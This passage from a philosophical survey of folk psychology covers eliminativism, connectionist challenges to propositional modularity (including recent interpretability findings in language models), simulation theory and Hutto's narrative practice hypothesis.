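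Defenders of everyday psychology denied that beliefs are threatened if they cannot be reduced to kinds of brain state. Donald Davidson had argued in 1970 that every particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. Anna's thought this morning that someone was knocking could be one pattern of activity in her brain, and the same thought tomorrow could be a quite different pattern. Both thoughts would be real, and either could send her to the door, even though neuroscientists would find no kind of brain state that all such thoughts share. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* argues similarly that the failure to reduce classical genetics to molecular genetics is no reason to eliminate classical genetics.

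Churchland had foreseen a defence roughly like this from functionalists, who hold that it does not matter what beliefs consist of. He answered with a story about alchemists, who explained why metals shine and melt by a spirit called mercury. Suppose that when modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist had said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being in a state that makes a thing reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in the same state. Chemists could not then have refuted him by failing to find a spirit, but he would have saved a terrible theory by a trick. Churchland suspected functionalists of doing the same for beliefs.

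The story illustrates how almost any theory can survive if its defenders make it abstract enough. Davidson's view is similarly limited, since it explains how there could be beliefs without a reduction but gives us no reason to think there are any.

Dennett and others protected the theory in another way. They thought that it describes how a rational person thinks, and people who fall short of an ideal do not refute it. Churchland replied by comparing two laws, which in words are roughly these:

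- If someone believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, he believes that *q*.
- If a gas has pressure *P*, volume *V* and quantity *μ*, then, barring very high pressure or density, it has temperature *PV*/*μR*, where *R* is a constant.

The law about belief relies on logical relations between propositions, just as the gas law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers. Neither law implies anything about what people ought to do. People happen to admire those who draw the right conclusions, but common sense also describes patterns that they do not admire. For example, someone who has set his heart on something is usually shattered to learn that he will not get it.

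### A telephone call from Arizona

Most defenders think the best reason to believe that beliefs exist is how well the theory works. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor imagines that a stranger telephones him in New York from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor says yes and names a flight. Several days later he gets off the plane, and the stranger is there to meet him. The stranger easily predicted Fodor's arrival by assuming that he wanted to come and meant what he said, whereas nobody could have predicted it by applying physics to the two men's bodies.

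In his 1981 paper, Churchland suggests how a false theory might work so well. He imagines a future neuroscience that describes brain states as complicated solids in a space of four or five dimensions. The sentences a person confidently accepts would be something like one-dimensional shadows of these solids. Shadows carry some information about what casts them, so people could get by with a theory about the shadows while missing most of what happens in the brain.

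This is only a possibility, and alchemists never achieved anything as reliable as arranging to meet a stranger at an airport. But a successful prediction supports some parts of a theory more than others. Ptolemy's followers could predict where the planets would appear, and they were right that the planets existed but wrong about how they moved. The stranger's success is good evidence that something in Fodor carried the information that he was going to Arizona and helped to get him there. It is weaker evidence that this was a separate state of the kind people mean by a belief.

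### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, concentrated on whether beliefs are separate states. They argued that people ordinarily assume propositional modularity, their term for the view that each belief is about something, each can cause other beliefs and actions, and a person can usually gain or lose one while keeping the rest. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

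People also assume that one belief can be active while another does nothing. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both, and people assume that there is normally a fact about which.

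Ramsey and colleagues then built a system for which such questions seem to make no sense. It was a connectionist network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths, called weights. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit, and its task was to judge sixteen propositions, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). In a typical network of this kind, each hidden unit *j* computes

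*h*ⱼ = *f*(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)

and the output unit computes

*y* = *f*(*c* + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*h*ⱼ).

Here the *x*ᵢ are the sixteen inputs, *w* and *v* are weights, *b* and *c* are adjustable numbers called biases, and *f* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the network gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training set.

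Each proposition entered the network as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The strings for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" contain eight ones each, six of them in the same positions, so the network uses many of the same weights to judge both. No part of it stores only the information that dogs have fur. It also makes no obvious sense to ask whether its information about paws played a role in its answer about fur.

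The researchers also trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of the first network in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but a connectionist could describe no feature common to all networks that store it. If human memory works like this, people who believe that dogs have fur are not a natural group about which psychologists could discover laws.

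Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if the best psychological account of memory is a network of this sort, then there are no beliefs. They added that it was too early to tell whether such an account would succeed, and that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd could take their argument as a reason to reject the networks.

Some critics thought they could find the missing beliefs. When the first network judges "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and that pattern might be the belief. But the pattern lasts only while the network is answering, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the network's dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while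 another is inactive, as Clouseau's beliefs can. They conceded that their argument would be in trouble if someone discovered a hidden way in which such networks keep propositions separate. Forster and Saidel argued in 1994 that a sufficiently sophisticated analysis can identify the stored information that matters on a particular occasion.

Other critics denied that folk psychology requires separate states. Dennett and John Heil argued that it requires far less than Ramsey and colleagues supposed. Radu Bogdan argues that commonsense psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people and implies nothing about how the mind is built. Frances Egan argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that folk psychology could still be true even if connectionism fails to vindicate it. Tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary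 idea of them.

The critics are right that nobody checks for separate brain states before saying what a person thinks. But people do care which of two reasons someone acted on. If a man helps his aunt to die, knowing both that she is in pain and that he will inherit her house, a court will want to know which of these moved him. If that question has an answer, something in the man must make that answer right. It has to be more than a convenient way of talking, though it need not be a separate part of his brain.

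Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the argument about the 1990 network and reviews what researchers have found in far larger ones. In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to a middle layer of GPT-J, a network trained on text. When they altered that layer, the network's output placed the tower in Rome and even advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. Information about one fact was therefore separable to some extent, but the result was fragile. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered network did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A newer method finds single concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, more readily than whole propositions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report no consensus on whether such networks have beliefs.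 These networks are not models of human memory, but they make it harder to argue that a system cannot keep propositions apart when it stores them in the same weights.

### Whether any brain state is about anything

Alexander Rosenberg's eliminativism is more radical. He denies that any brain state has content, or is about anything. In *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018), he applies this view to historians, who explain what people did by what they believed and wanted. If he is right, all such explanations are false, however carefully historians have studied the documents.

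Content is odd because a thought can be about something absent or unreal, and can be wrong, while physical states usually cannot. Anna's thought is about a visitor, but the noise may have been a loose shutter, and a visitor who does not exist cannot act on her neurons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such puzzles have led Rosenberg and some others to conclude that there is no content in the brain, and without content there are no beliefs or desires.

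Philosophers have tried for decades to explain how content could arise from ordinary natural processes. Chalmers describes two ideas that most of their theories use. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about. On this view, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge at a particular angle is in view. The second is that what a state represents depends on the behaviour it leads to. Many philosophers combine the two ideas, because information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and behaviour often fails to settle exactly what a state is about. Nobody has a complete theory, which Rosenberg can treat as a sign that there is nothing to explain. But the neurons that respond to edges are a modest counterexample, unless he can explain their role in vision without treating them as representing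 anything.

### Whether an eliminativist can believe eliminativism

A common objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. C. D. Broad made the point in 1925, before the view had its present name. Anyone who says there are no mental states must think that people who believe in them are mistaken, but a mistaken judgement is itself a mental state.

Churchland discusses a version of the self-refutation objection that is about meaning. The premise is that a statement is just a string of noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the eliminativist's own statement is meaningless and cannot be true.

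Churchland replies that this argument relies on the theory that words get their meaning from beliefs and intentions. An eliminativist rejects that theory along with the rest of folk psychology, so his critics can't simply assume it. Patricia Churchland supplied a parallel from the seventeenth century, when people thought that living things differed from dead ones because they contained vital spirit. A critic could have told someone who denied that vital spirit existed that, if he was right, he had none himself, so he must be dead and his words must mean nothing. This objection depends on the idea that vital spirit keeps people alive, which he denied.

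This is why many philosophers think that the self-refutation objection begs the question. But just as someone who denies that vital spirit exists must eventually explain what being alive is, an eliminativist must eventually explain, without mentioning beliefs, what it is to assert something and to be right or wrong about it. Churchland hoped that neuroscience would supply such an explanation. The task is harder for Rosenberg, because he cannot explain how his sentences are about history by pointing to something in his brain that is about history. Still, an eliminativist who has not yet explained assertion has an unfinished theory but has not contradicted himself.

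### Habits, tennis and a bear

In *Explaining Our Actions*, Carruthers accepts that people have beliefs but argues that they explain a great many actions wrongly. A short article, *Illusions of Intentionality*, describes some of his cases. A man comes down to the kitchen in the morning, takes out the grinder and the coffee pot, and fetches the beans. If someone asks why, he will say that he wanted coffee and knew he had to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this explanation is false. The man had such reasons when he was forming the habit, but now the sight of the kitchen sets off the whole sequence, and he has no goal of making coffee, even unconsciously. People notice this only when something goes wrong. For example, someone who goes to the bathroom for nail scissors on a dark afternoon and switches on the light may find himself brushing his teeth.

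Fast skilled actions are a different case. A first serve in professional men's tennis often travels at more than 125 miles an hour and reaches the receiver in about half a second. He takes almost that long to become conscious of anything he sees. A separate, faster visual system guides his arm, so he begins his return before he is aware of where the ball is going. Afterwards he may say that he saw it coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court, but he is wrong if he means that he consciously saw and decided.

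Strong emotion can also move people directly. A hiker who meets a bear may turn and run before she has formed any goal, because her brain has registered danger and produced an urge to flee. She will probably say later that she wanted to get to safety. According to Carruthers, people make these mistakes because they interpret behaviour, including their own, in terms of beliefs and desires so quickly and smoothly that they do not notice they are doing it.

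Carruthers accepts more of the theory as an account of deliberate decisions. In *Pleasure and Desire* he writes that there is "much that the standard model gets right" about decisions people make in the light of their beliefs and desires, though it overlooks how much those decisions depend on pleasure and displeasure. *Decision-Making and Goals*, a chapter of the book, defends the reality of goals and intentions. But Carruthers revises the account of desire. He thinks that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, so a desire represents how valuable the thing is and can be correct or incorrect. On the usual view, a desire is a propositional attitude that can be unsatisfied but not mistaken.

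He also thinks that people mistake some of their intentions for beliefs. His example in *Belief and Knowledge* is a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. She would call the result a belief, but he thinks that in many such cases it is an intention to reason and act from then on as if the defendant were guilty.

### Limiting the theory or refuting it

The cases of habit, skill and emotion need not refute the theory. Chemists still use the gas law, even though it fails at very high pressures, because they know roughly where it fails. Folk psychology might likewise be true of actions that people choose for reasons but not apply to the tennis player's return. People already partly accept such a limit when they say that someone acted out of habit or ran away in a panic, and do not always look for a reason.

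If defenders restrict a theory only after each failure, they could save any theory, and Churchland could count the coffee and the tennis as further retreats. The restriction is legitimate if there is a way to tell which actions the theory covers without looking at where it fails. For fast actions, psychologists can measure whether a person began to move before he was aware of what he was responding to. For habits, they can change what a person wants and see whether he carries on regardless, as the man with the toothbrush did.

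The argument from everyday success is weaker even if only routine behaviour lacks beliefs and desires as its causes. A woman whose husband makes coffee every morning can predict what he will do in the kitchen by assuming that he wants coffee, and she will be right nearly every time. If Carruthers is right, her explanation is false just as often. Successful predictions about routine behaviour are therefore poor evidence that beliefs and desires caused it. Fodor's trip to Arizona is much better evidence, because he did not fly there out of habit, and it is hard to see what could have caused the trip except something very like a belief about the lecture and a wish to give it.

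Carruthers's account of desire concerns deliberate choice, where the theory is supposed to work best. If he is right, philosophers have misdescribed desire, one of the theory's two main posits. But the state he describes still leads people to choose one thing over another and combines with their beliefs to produce intentions. Lewis allowed a mental term to name whatever comes close enough to filling its role. By that standard, Carruthers has corrected the theory of desire but given no reason to stop believing in desires.

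## The view that people simulate one another

Churchland and Fodor disagreed about whether the commonsense theory of mind is true, but both assumed that people use one. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, working independently, challenged that assumption, and Alvin Goldman soon joined them. They held that Anna's flatmate understands her mainly by using his own mind as a model of hers. Morton calls such accounts information-poor, because the routines they describe contain no assumptions about how one state of mind leads to another. Gordon (2025) recalls in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* that simulation was attractive partly because the brain would not have to acquire, store and apply a theory.

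### Deciding on Anna's behalf

Suppose the flatmate is on his way home and sees, from across the street, a visitor knocking at the front door. He knows that Anna is inside alone. According to simulation theory, he goes through roughly five mental steps to predict what she will do.

1. He takes on her situation by imagining that he is alone in the hall.
2. He adopts the beliefs and desires that go with it, but only in pretence: someone is knocking, and he wants to know who it is before he opens the door.
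3. He lets his ordinary decision-making work on these pretend beliefs and desires. He does not ask what people generally do when they hear a knock. He makes up his mind as he would if he were really there, and decides to look through the peep-hole.
4. He stops the decision from becoming an action, so he does not stoop and squint on the pavement. Simulationists say that his decision-making is running off-line.
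5. He attributes the decision to Anna and expects her to look.

The flatmate may do all this without noticing. Goldman argues in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989) that most simulation is quick and automatic, as other skills become with practice. The flatmate also doesn't have to arrive at a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often expect only that some actions would be unsurprising and others very surprising. When he imagines Anna's situation, he could find some actions attractive without settling on one.

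Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Gordon's 1986 example of hearing footsteps in the basement. Someone who imagines hearing them changes one fact and keeps everything else the same. Intruders are still frightening, and footsteps are still unlikely unless there is an intruder, so he can decide what to do without first listing everything he knows about burglary. To simulate someone else, he must also adjust for how she differs from him. A chess novice predicting a master's next move has to imagine having the master's skill as well as facing the same board, and he will probably fail.

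Goldman thinks that some everyday predictions are hard to explain except by simulation. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Asked who would be more upset, 96 per cent said Tees. Goldman finds it incredible that they all had a tacit theory which covered the case. A theory-theorist could answer that they needed only one simple principle, that a near miss is more upsetting than a wide one. Jokes are a better example, because people can often tell whether a friend will find a joke funny without anything like a general theory of humour. They apparently do it by noticing whether they find it funny themselves.

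### Working backwards by trial

To explain what Anna did, the flatmate has to reason from her action back to her beliefs and desires. He comes in and finds her stooping at the peep-hole. His decision-making takes in beliefs and desires and produces decisions, and it cannot simply run in reverse, so he has to guess. He might suppose that she wants to clean the lens, and find that in her place he would have fetched a cloth. He then supposes that she thinks someone is knocking, and this time he finds that he would have gone to the peep-hole.

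Goldman describes the same procedure in chess. If an opponent makes a surprising move, a player may guess at a new strategy, then check whether he could have arrived at it from the opponent's earlier position and whether it would have led him to make that move. Gordon called this kind of reasoning "hypothetico-practical" in 1986. The flatmate acts on his hypothesis in imagination and compares the result with what Anna does, whereas a scientist deduces what would follow from a hypothesis and compares that with what she observes.

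Goldman thinks the guesses start with what the other person can perceive from where she is, and with basic likings, such as those for food and warmth, that people assume everyone shares. But several guesses may pass the test. Anna might be at the peep-hole because she is expecting a parcel, and the flatmate cannot tell by simulation alone whether that is more likely than a knock.

Churchland objected that simulation might produce predictions but not explanations, because explaining an event requires grasping the general pattern to which it belongs. Goldman replied that an explanation only needs to rule out the other ways the event could have happened. This seems right about ordinary conversation. If a visitor asks why Anna is at the door and the flatmate says that she heard a knock, the flatmate has ruled out other reasons, such as the parcel and the dirty lens, and the visitor will be satisfied.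 But if the flatmate says that she *thinks* someone is knocking, he assumes that a thought could have brought her there, which eliminativists dispute.

### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

The founders of simulation theory disagreed about the last step, in which the flatmate attributes something to Anna, and their disagreement affects how much of the practice anyone could refute.

On Goldman's account, once the flatmate has a pretend belief or decision, he introspects it, classifies it as a belief or a decision, and judges that Anna is in a state of the same kind. Goldman thinks the flatmate can classify it because beliefs and other mental states have intrinsic qualities that people can detect in themselves. Eliminativists can criticize this version most easily, because the flatmate makes a claim about what his states are when he sorts them into beliefs and desires. Sellars's story suggested that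 people could make such reports fluently and sincerely and still be using a mistaken scheme.

Gordon thinks that the flatmate hardly needs to look inward. In *Simulation Without Introspection or Inference from Me to You* (1995), he asks readers whether they believe that Neptune has rings. He suspects that most of them ask themselves whether Neptune has rings, and say that they believe it if the answer is yes, without searching themselves for a feeling of belief. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because a person answers a question about the mind by answering a simpler one about the world.

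The same routine works for other people if the flatmate imagines *being* Anna, rather than merely himself in her place. Gordon compares this with acting. An actor who is thoroughly in character uses "I" for the character, and does not keep stopping to work out how he himself would feel and then transfer the answer to the character. Likewise, if the flatmate plays Anna, asks "Is someone knocking?" and answers yes, he already represents her as believing it, without needing to compare her states with his own.

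In his 2025 paper, Gordon goes further and argues that people usually explain actions without mentioning beliefs. If someone steps to one side on a path, we say that she did it because there was a puddle. We treat the puddle as a fact available to everyone, and we mention beliefs only when this fails, for example when a man absorbed in his phone walks into the water. So the flatmate would normally say that Anna went to the door because someone was knocking. He has to say that she *thought* someone was knocking only when he learns that the noise was a loose shutter.

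If Gordon is right, much of what people say to explain one another's actions is about things like doors, visitors and puddles, and no discovery about the brain could show it to be false. But this is true only of explanations that do not mention beliefs. Eliminativists could accept all of those and still reject the explanation of what Anna did when there was no visitor, because it mentions her belief.

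Heal claims less than either of them. She mainly argues that to follow another person's thinking, one has to think about the same subject matter. Barker, who cites her on this, imagines three pupils taking a mathematics test. Alice is good at mathematics, Betty always divides when she should multiply, and Carol thinks that "five" means nine. Asked for twenty times five, Alice will presumably answer 100, Betty 4 and Carol 180. No amount of psychological knowledge would be enough to predict these answers, because one would still have to do the sums.

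Heal's argument is partly a priori, so it does not rest entirely on experiments. What a person will conclude depends on how her thoughts bear on one another. Almost anything she knows might be relevant, and nobody has a theory for determining in advance what is relevant to what. An interpreter therefore has to think about the subject matter himself. Experiments on mechanisms are unlikely to overturn the argument because it does not depend on any particular mechanism, such as an off-line decision system. The argument also does little to defend the existence of beliefs. Barker remarks that eliminativists could agree that predicting people requires copying their inferences, although they would probably want to describe the process in other terms.

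### No theory, so nothing false

Near the end of his 1989 paper, Goldman briefly applies the simulation view to eliminativism, and credits the point to Gordon. Eliminativists argue that the theory people use to interpret one another is false. If people use no such theory, and no set of commonsense generalisations defines the mental words, that argument loses an important premise.

Goldman supports this by arguing that ordinary people do not know the laws that such a theory would need. One such law might be that if there is a red block in front of someone, she will believe that there is. This is false as stated, because she must also be looking, in decent light, and must not be colour-blind or drugged. Hardly anyone could complete the list of conditions. A blind person may also understand perfectly well what a belief is without knowing the laws of visual belief that sighted people are supposed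 to share. Davies replies that similar complaints would apply to the grammar that speakers are thought to know tacitly. Goldman's examples therefore count against a theory that people could write down, but much less against a tacit one.

How people find out what others believe is also a separate question from what "belief" means. A mother can tell that her child has a fever by touching his forehead, even if the word "temperature" gets its meaning from a theory of heat. Goldman admits that simulation theory is "officially neutral" about the meaning of mental terms and could even be combined with the view that a theory defines them. He rejects that view because he thinks ordinary people have no suitable theory, so his case against eliminativism still depends on the complaints that Davies answers.

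Goldman also allows that people use generalisations, such as that someone who gets into the driver's seat usually starts the car, or that Jones greets people with a smile while Brown grunts. He suggests that adults may store the results of many past simulations and later rely on these without simulating again. Such generalisations can be false, even if simulation produced them. Stich and Ravenscroft accept that something that makes no claims cannot make false ones, but they deny that this settles the matter.

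### Barker's claim that a simulator cannot be badly wrong

Barker argues for a stronger conclusion. He had worried that if natural selection gave people a theory of mind, it might be as wrong as the idea that motion requires force. He argues that if people simulate one another, natural selection did not have to produce a theory, only a way for a mind that already worked to run in a pretending mode.

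A simulator will still behave as though he had a theory. Suppose the flatmate's own reasoning takes him from "Smith is a banker" and "Every banker is rich" to "Smith is rich". When he simulates Brown, who believes both premises, he will expect Brown to believe the conclusion. He acts as if he knew a psychological law about what people with those beliefs conclude, though he has never stored one. Barker calls these as-if laws, taken together, an operative theory, and says that it "cannot be radically misguided", because its contents reflect how human minds actually operate.

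This is persuasive as an account of how people predict what beliefs and desires will lead to. If the flatmate and Brown reason in the same way, the flatmate's expectations about Brown's reasoning should be about right, at least where pretend beliefs have the same effects as real ones. People in experiments sometimes confidently predict the wrong thing, which gives some reason to doubt that pretend beliefs always have the same effects.

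But two people with similar minds may both describe their own mental states incorrectly. Two fishermen who grew up calling whales fish can each predict correctly what the other will call a fish, but both are wrong about whales. Similarly, if Carruthers is right about habits, a wife with the same coffee-making habit as her husband could simulate him and correctly predict that he will reach for the grinder, yet be wrong to say that he wanted coffee. He would agree with her because their minds are alike, so neither would correct the other.

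Barker's partial answer is that children acquire the concepts of belief and desire by simulating others, so the relations between the concepts come to mirror the relations between the states. That would make it likely that "belief" picks out some real pattern in how people infer and act, which might be enough for beliefs to exist on Lewis's account. But it would not show that the pattern comes from separate states, each able to have effects on its own, as Ramsey and colleagues thought common sense assumes. A simulator whose memory worked like their small network would predict people with similar memories very well, but on their view neither the simulator nor those people would have beliefs.

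### Where the concept of belief comes from

Gary Fuller and Heal both pressed Gordon on what it takes to attribute a belief. Someone can catch Anna's nervousness, as people catch yawns, without judging that she is nervous. Similarly, the flatmate can run through her thoughts in imagination without judging that they are hers. To make that judgement, he seems to need the concept of a belief. If he gets that concept from a theory, simulationists have removed the theory from the middle of the process but still need it at the end.

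Goldman accepts that simulation presupposes such concepts, and thinks people get them mainly by introspection. This requires beliefs to have some inner mark by which people recognise them, and the question about Neptune makes that doubtful.

Gordon tries to build the concept of belief from simpler abilities. Adults teach a two-year-old who is gazing at a banana to say "I want banana", and she soon says it only when she does want one. They could also teach her to put "I believe" in front of her assertions, so that she says "I believe it's raining" whenever she would have said "It's raining". She would then report her own beliefs reliably without knowing what a belief is. This training resembles what Jones gave Dick in Sellars's story, except that nobody needs a theory of inner episodes to give it.

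At this stage the child is only repeating a phrase, because she doesn't yet understand that a belief can be false. Gordon thinks she comes to understand this when she simulates people for whom the facts are different, and finds herself saying things in their role that she would deny in her own. Memory can help too. If she once took a sponge for a rock, she may later reconstruct why she acted as she did by pretending again that it was a rock. Finally, she realises that what she now regards as fact may look like a mere belief from another point of view.

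This is an attractive account of how children could come to talk about beliefs, but Davies doubts that it explains what the talk means. On Gordon's early formulation, to say that Anna believes someone is knocking is to assert "Someone is knocking" while simulating her. Suppose the flatmate does this carefully but does not know that she is wearing headphones. He has followed Gordon's rule, but what he says about Anna is false, so its truth must depend on more than following the rule. Davies suggests that the rule might refer to an *ideal* simulation of Anna, which would include the headphones, but leaves open whether this would work.

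Dokic argues that simulation cannot meet an essential requirement for mastering the concept of belief, and that people meet it by referring to beliefs and generalising about them. The flatmate can understand the sentence "Everything Anna believes about the visitor is false" before he knows anything she believes about the visitor, so he has nothing yet to assert in her role. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that simulation makes everyday talk safe from refutation, because saying that Anna has three false beliefs about the visitor implies that beliefs exist.

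### Whether a simulator has a theory after all

Dennett doubted from the start that simulation could work without a theory. He wrote that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend on how much he knows about bridge engineering. He asked why pretending to have someone's beliefs should be different. Goldman answered that people need a theory to simulate a bridge because they do not work like one. To simulate another person, they need only start from similar states and let a similar process run, which they can do without knowing how the process works.

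Davies shows that this answer may not be enough. On one influential account, a person tacitly knows a rule if some mechanism in him takes him from states that correspond to the rule's premises to a state that corresponds to its conclusion, as the rule would in a proof. Suppose the flatmate imagines "I believe that someone is knocking" and "I want to know who it is", and his decision system takes him to "I intend to look". A psychological theory would contain a law connecting these three states. Because his decision system makes the transition that the law describes, on this account he tacitly knows the law, and the two views are no longer distinct.

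How serious this is depends on what counts as a theory. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols apply the word to any internally represented body of information, or misinformation, about psychological processes. Simulationists could insist on a narrower definition, such as a set of laws stored as sentences. But they could then refute theory-theory without making their own view any more likely, since people might use information stored in some other form.

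Davies prefers to redescribe what the flatmate imagines. If the flatmate really takes on Anna's point of view, he thinks, in pretence, "Someone is knocking" rather than "I believe that someone is knocking", and reasons from there. His thoughts are about the door and the visitor, so a mechanism that connects these thoughts is no more a theory about minds than his ability to do arithmetic is.

Barker's experience as a programmer suggests another way to distinguish the two views. He wrote a small reasoning program called ProtoThinker and gave it two ways of predicting what people believe. In the simulation version, the program takes a person's known beliefs, runs its own reasoning on them off-line, and attributes the results to the person. For the theory version, he first tried to supply a list of psychological laws. This failed because people do not usually draw conclusions that conflict with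 their other beliefs, and the program could detect such conflicts only by working through the inferences. He finally gave this version a separate module containing a complete copy of the program's reasoning system. The two versions made equally good predictions, but the theory version needed hundreds of times more computing resources. Barker concedes that other designs might do better, and the program could predict only beliefs, not desires or actions.

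The two versions agree, but they can go wrong in different ways. A programmer could alter only the copy in the module, which would give the program a false view of how things like itself reason. This cannot happen in the simulation version, because the program uses the same system to understand others and to think. Stich and Nichols draw a similar line. According to Davies, they hold that simulation theory is correct if people predict others with the same information they use to make their own decisions, whether or not anyone calls that information a theory.

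By that standard, the collapse objection gives eliminativists little help. If the flatmate's own decision system counts as a tacit theory of how people decide, he necessarily fits that theory, and Anna fits it to the extent that she resembles him. Eliminativists would do better to attack what he says after the simulation, when he calls one of her states a belief and another a desire.

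## The view that people learn a practice of giving reasons

Theory-theorists and simulationists both assume that Anna's flatmate can combine a belief and a desire to make sense of what she does. Theory-theorists say he has stored principles for doing this, while simulationists say his own decision-making already works that way. Hutto objects that neither account explains how the flatmate acquired this ability. According to Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis, children normally learn it from stories about people who act for reasons, with help from adults. He denies that they learn a theory, so if he is right, eliminativists again seem to have nothing to refute.

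### Beliefs, desires and reasons

Hutto wants to explain how people account for actions done for reasons, which is narrower than explaining how they attribute mental states in general. He holds that acting for a reason requires at least a belief and a desire that fit together and that the person acts on. "He left the party because he believed the host had insulted him" mentions only a belief, but it implies that the man cared more about avoiding insults than about anything else the party offered. Hutto calls any account of a person's reason for acting on a particular occasion a folk-psychological narrative. A very short example is "Anna went to the door because she thought someone was knocking." A fuller version might mention that she is a nervous person and that burglars broke into the house next door last month.

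Someone can know what another person believes or wants without understanding her reasons. Hutto points out that a very simple rule is enough to attribute many beliefs: if someone sincerely says something is so, she believes it. A small child who knows that a man likes yoghurt can predict that he will take some from the fridge. But suppose he eats it because he thinks it will make him healthy. To understand this, the child has to connect his belief about yoghurt with a wish to be healthy, even if nobody has mentioned that wish. Hutto therefore thinks psychologists make too much of the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can tell that another person will act on a mistaken belief. A child who passes has learned something about belief, but she may not yet understand what it is to act for a reason.

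Hutto lists four things that a competent adult needs, slightly reworded here:

1. a practical understanding of attitudes such as believing and wanting;
2. a capacity to represent their contents, which we put in "that" clauses;
3. an understanding of how these attitudes combine with one another, and with perception and emotion;
4. an ability to apply all this to a particular person, allowing for her character and circumstances.

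He offers the narrative practice hypothesis to explain only the third and fourth. Children must have some grasp of belief and desire before the stories can teach them much, and he gives a separate account of how they get it. They must also be able to identify with a character in imagination, so something like simulation plays a part.

Long before that, infants respond to other people without attributing beliefs to them. *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice* (Gallagher and Hutto, 2008) describes these early abilities in terms borrowed from the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen. Primary intersubjectivity is an infant's direct responsiveness to other people. Secondary intersubjectivity begins at around one year, when infants start to understand people through the practical situations they share.

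### Little Red Riding Hood

Hutto's main example is Little Red Riding Hood. A girl hears that her grandmother is ill. She wants to make her feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. When she arrives, she mistakes the wolf in the bed for her grandmother. When she realises it is a wolf, she runs away because she knows that wolves hurt people. A child who follows this story has met a desire and a belief that together lead to an action, a false belief that comes from a misleading appearance, and a fear that changes what someone does.

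Adults reading such a story aloud usually put on voices, hint at what the characters are feeling, and stop to ask questions like "Why do you think she did that?" A child might answer that the girl went up to the bed because she wanted to see the wolf. The adult can then point out that the girl didn't know it was the wolf. In this way the child practises giving explanations, and the adult corrects them.

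Other stories teach her which differences between people to adjust for. A more suspicious girl would have looked harder at the figure in the bed, and a greedy one might have eaten the treats on the way. Theory-theorists usually deal with such differences by adding "barring certain conditions" to their laws. Hutto thinks this leaves out much of the skill, because someone could know the laws and still not know which conditions matter in Anna's case.

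Some philosophers have argued that folk psychology must be largely innate because children hear too little to learn it from. Goldman remarked that few children have mothers who recite platitudes about the mind. Hutto agrees, but he thinks children can find the pattern of beliefs and desires leading to actions in the stories they hear. If we replaced "wants" and "thinks" in the fairy tale with meaningless symbols, we could still see how the two kinds of state lead to actions. Connectionist networks, like the small one that judged sentences about dogs and fish, have learned grammatical patterns from examples alone. The belief-desire pattern is simpler than most grammar, so Hutto expects children's brains to pick it up easily.

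He admits that he has no precise data on how many such stories children hear. Tollefsen, reviewing his 2008 book *Folk Psychological Narratives* under the same title, doubts that the stories contain what he needs. She looked through her own children's books and found that the Curious George books describe what the monkey George does but hardly ever explain why. They mention emotions, as when George is scared, but seldom beliefs or desires. If a parent has to supply "because he thought the man wanted a pizza", the child learns about reasons from the parent rather than from the book.

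Hutto can reply that he never meant only books. He also counts gossip and casual conversation about why people did things, and he treats telling a story as part of the practice. This answers Tollefsen but makes Hutto's hypothesis less distinctive, because few theory-theorists would deny that children learn to explain actions by joining conversations in which people explain them.

Tollefsen also suspects Hutto of changing the subject. Those who think folk psychology is innate usually mean the ability to understand and attribute beliefs and desires. They could agree that the richer ability to tell someone's story comes from culture. Eliminativists could respond similarly, because Hutto's stories teach children how to combine beliefs and desires into reasons, and eliminativists deny that beliefs and desires exist.

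### Asking Anna

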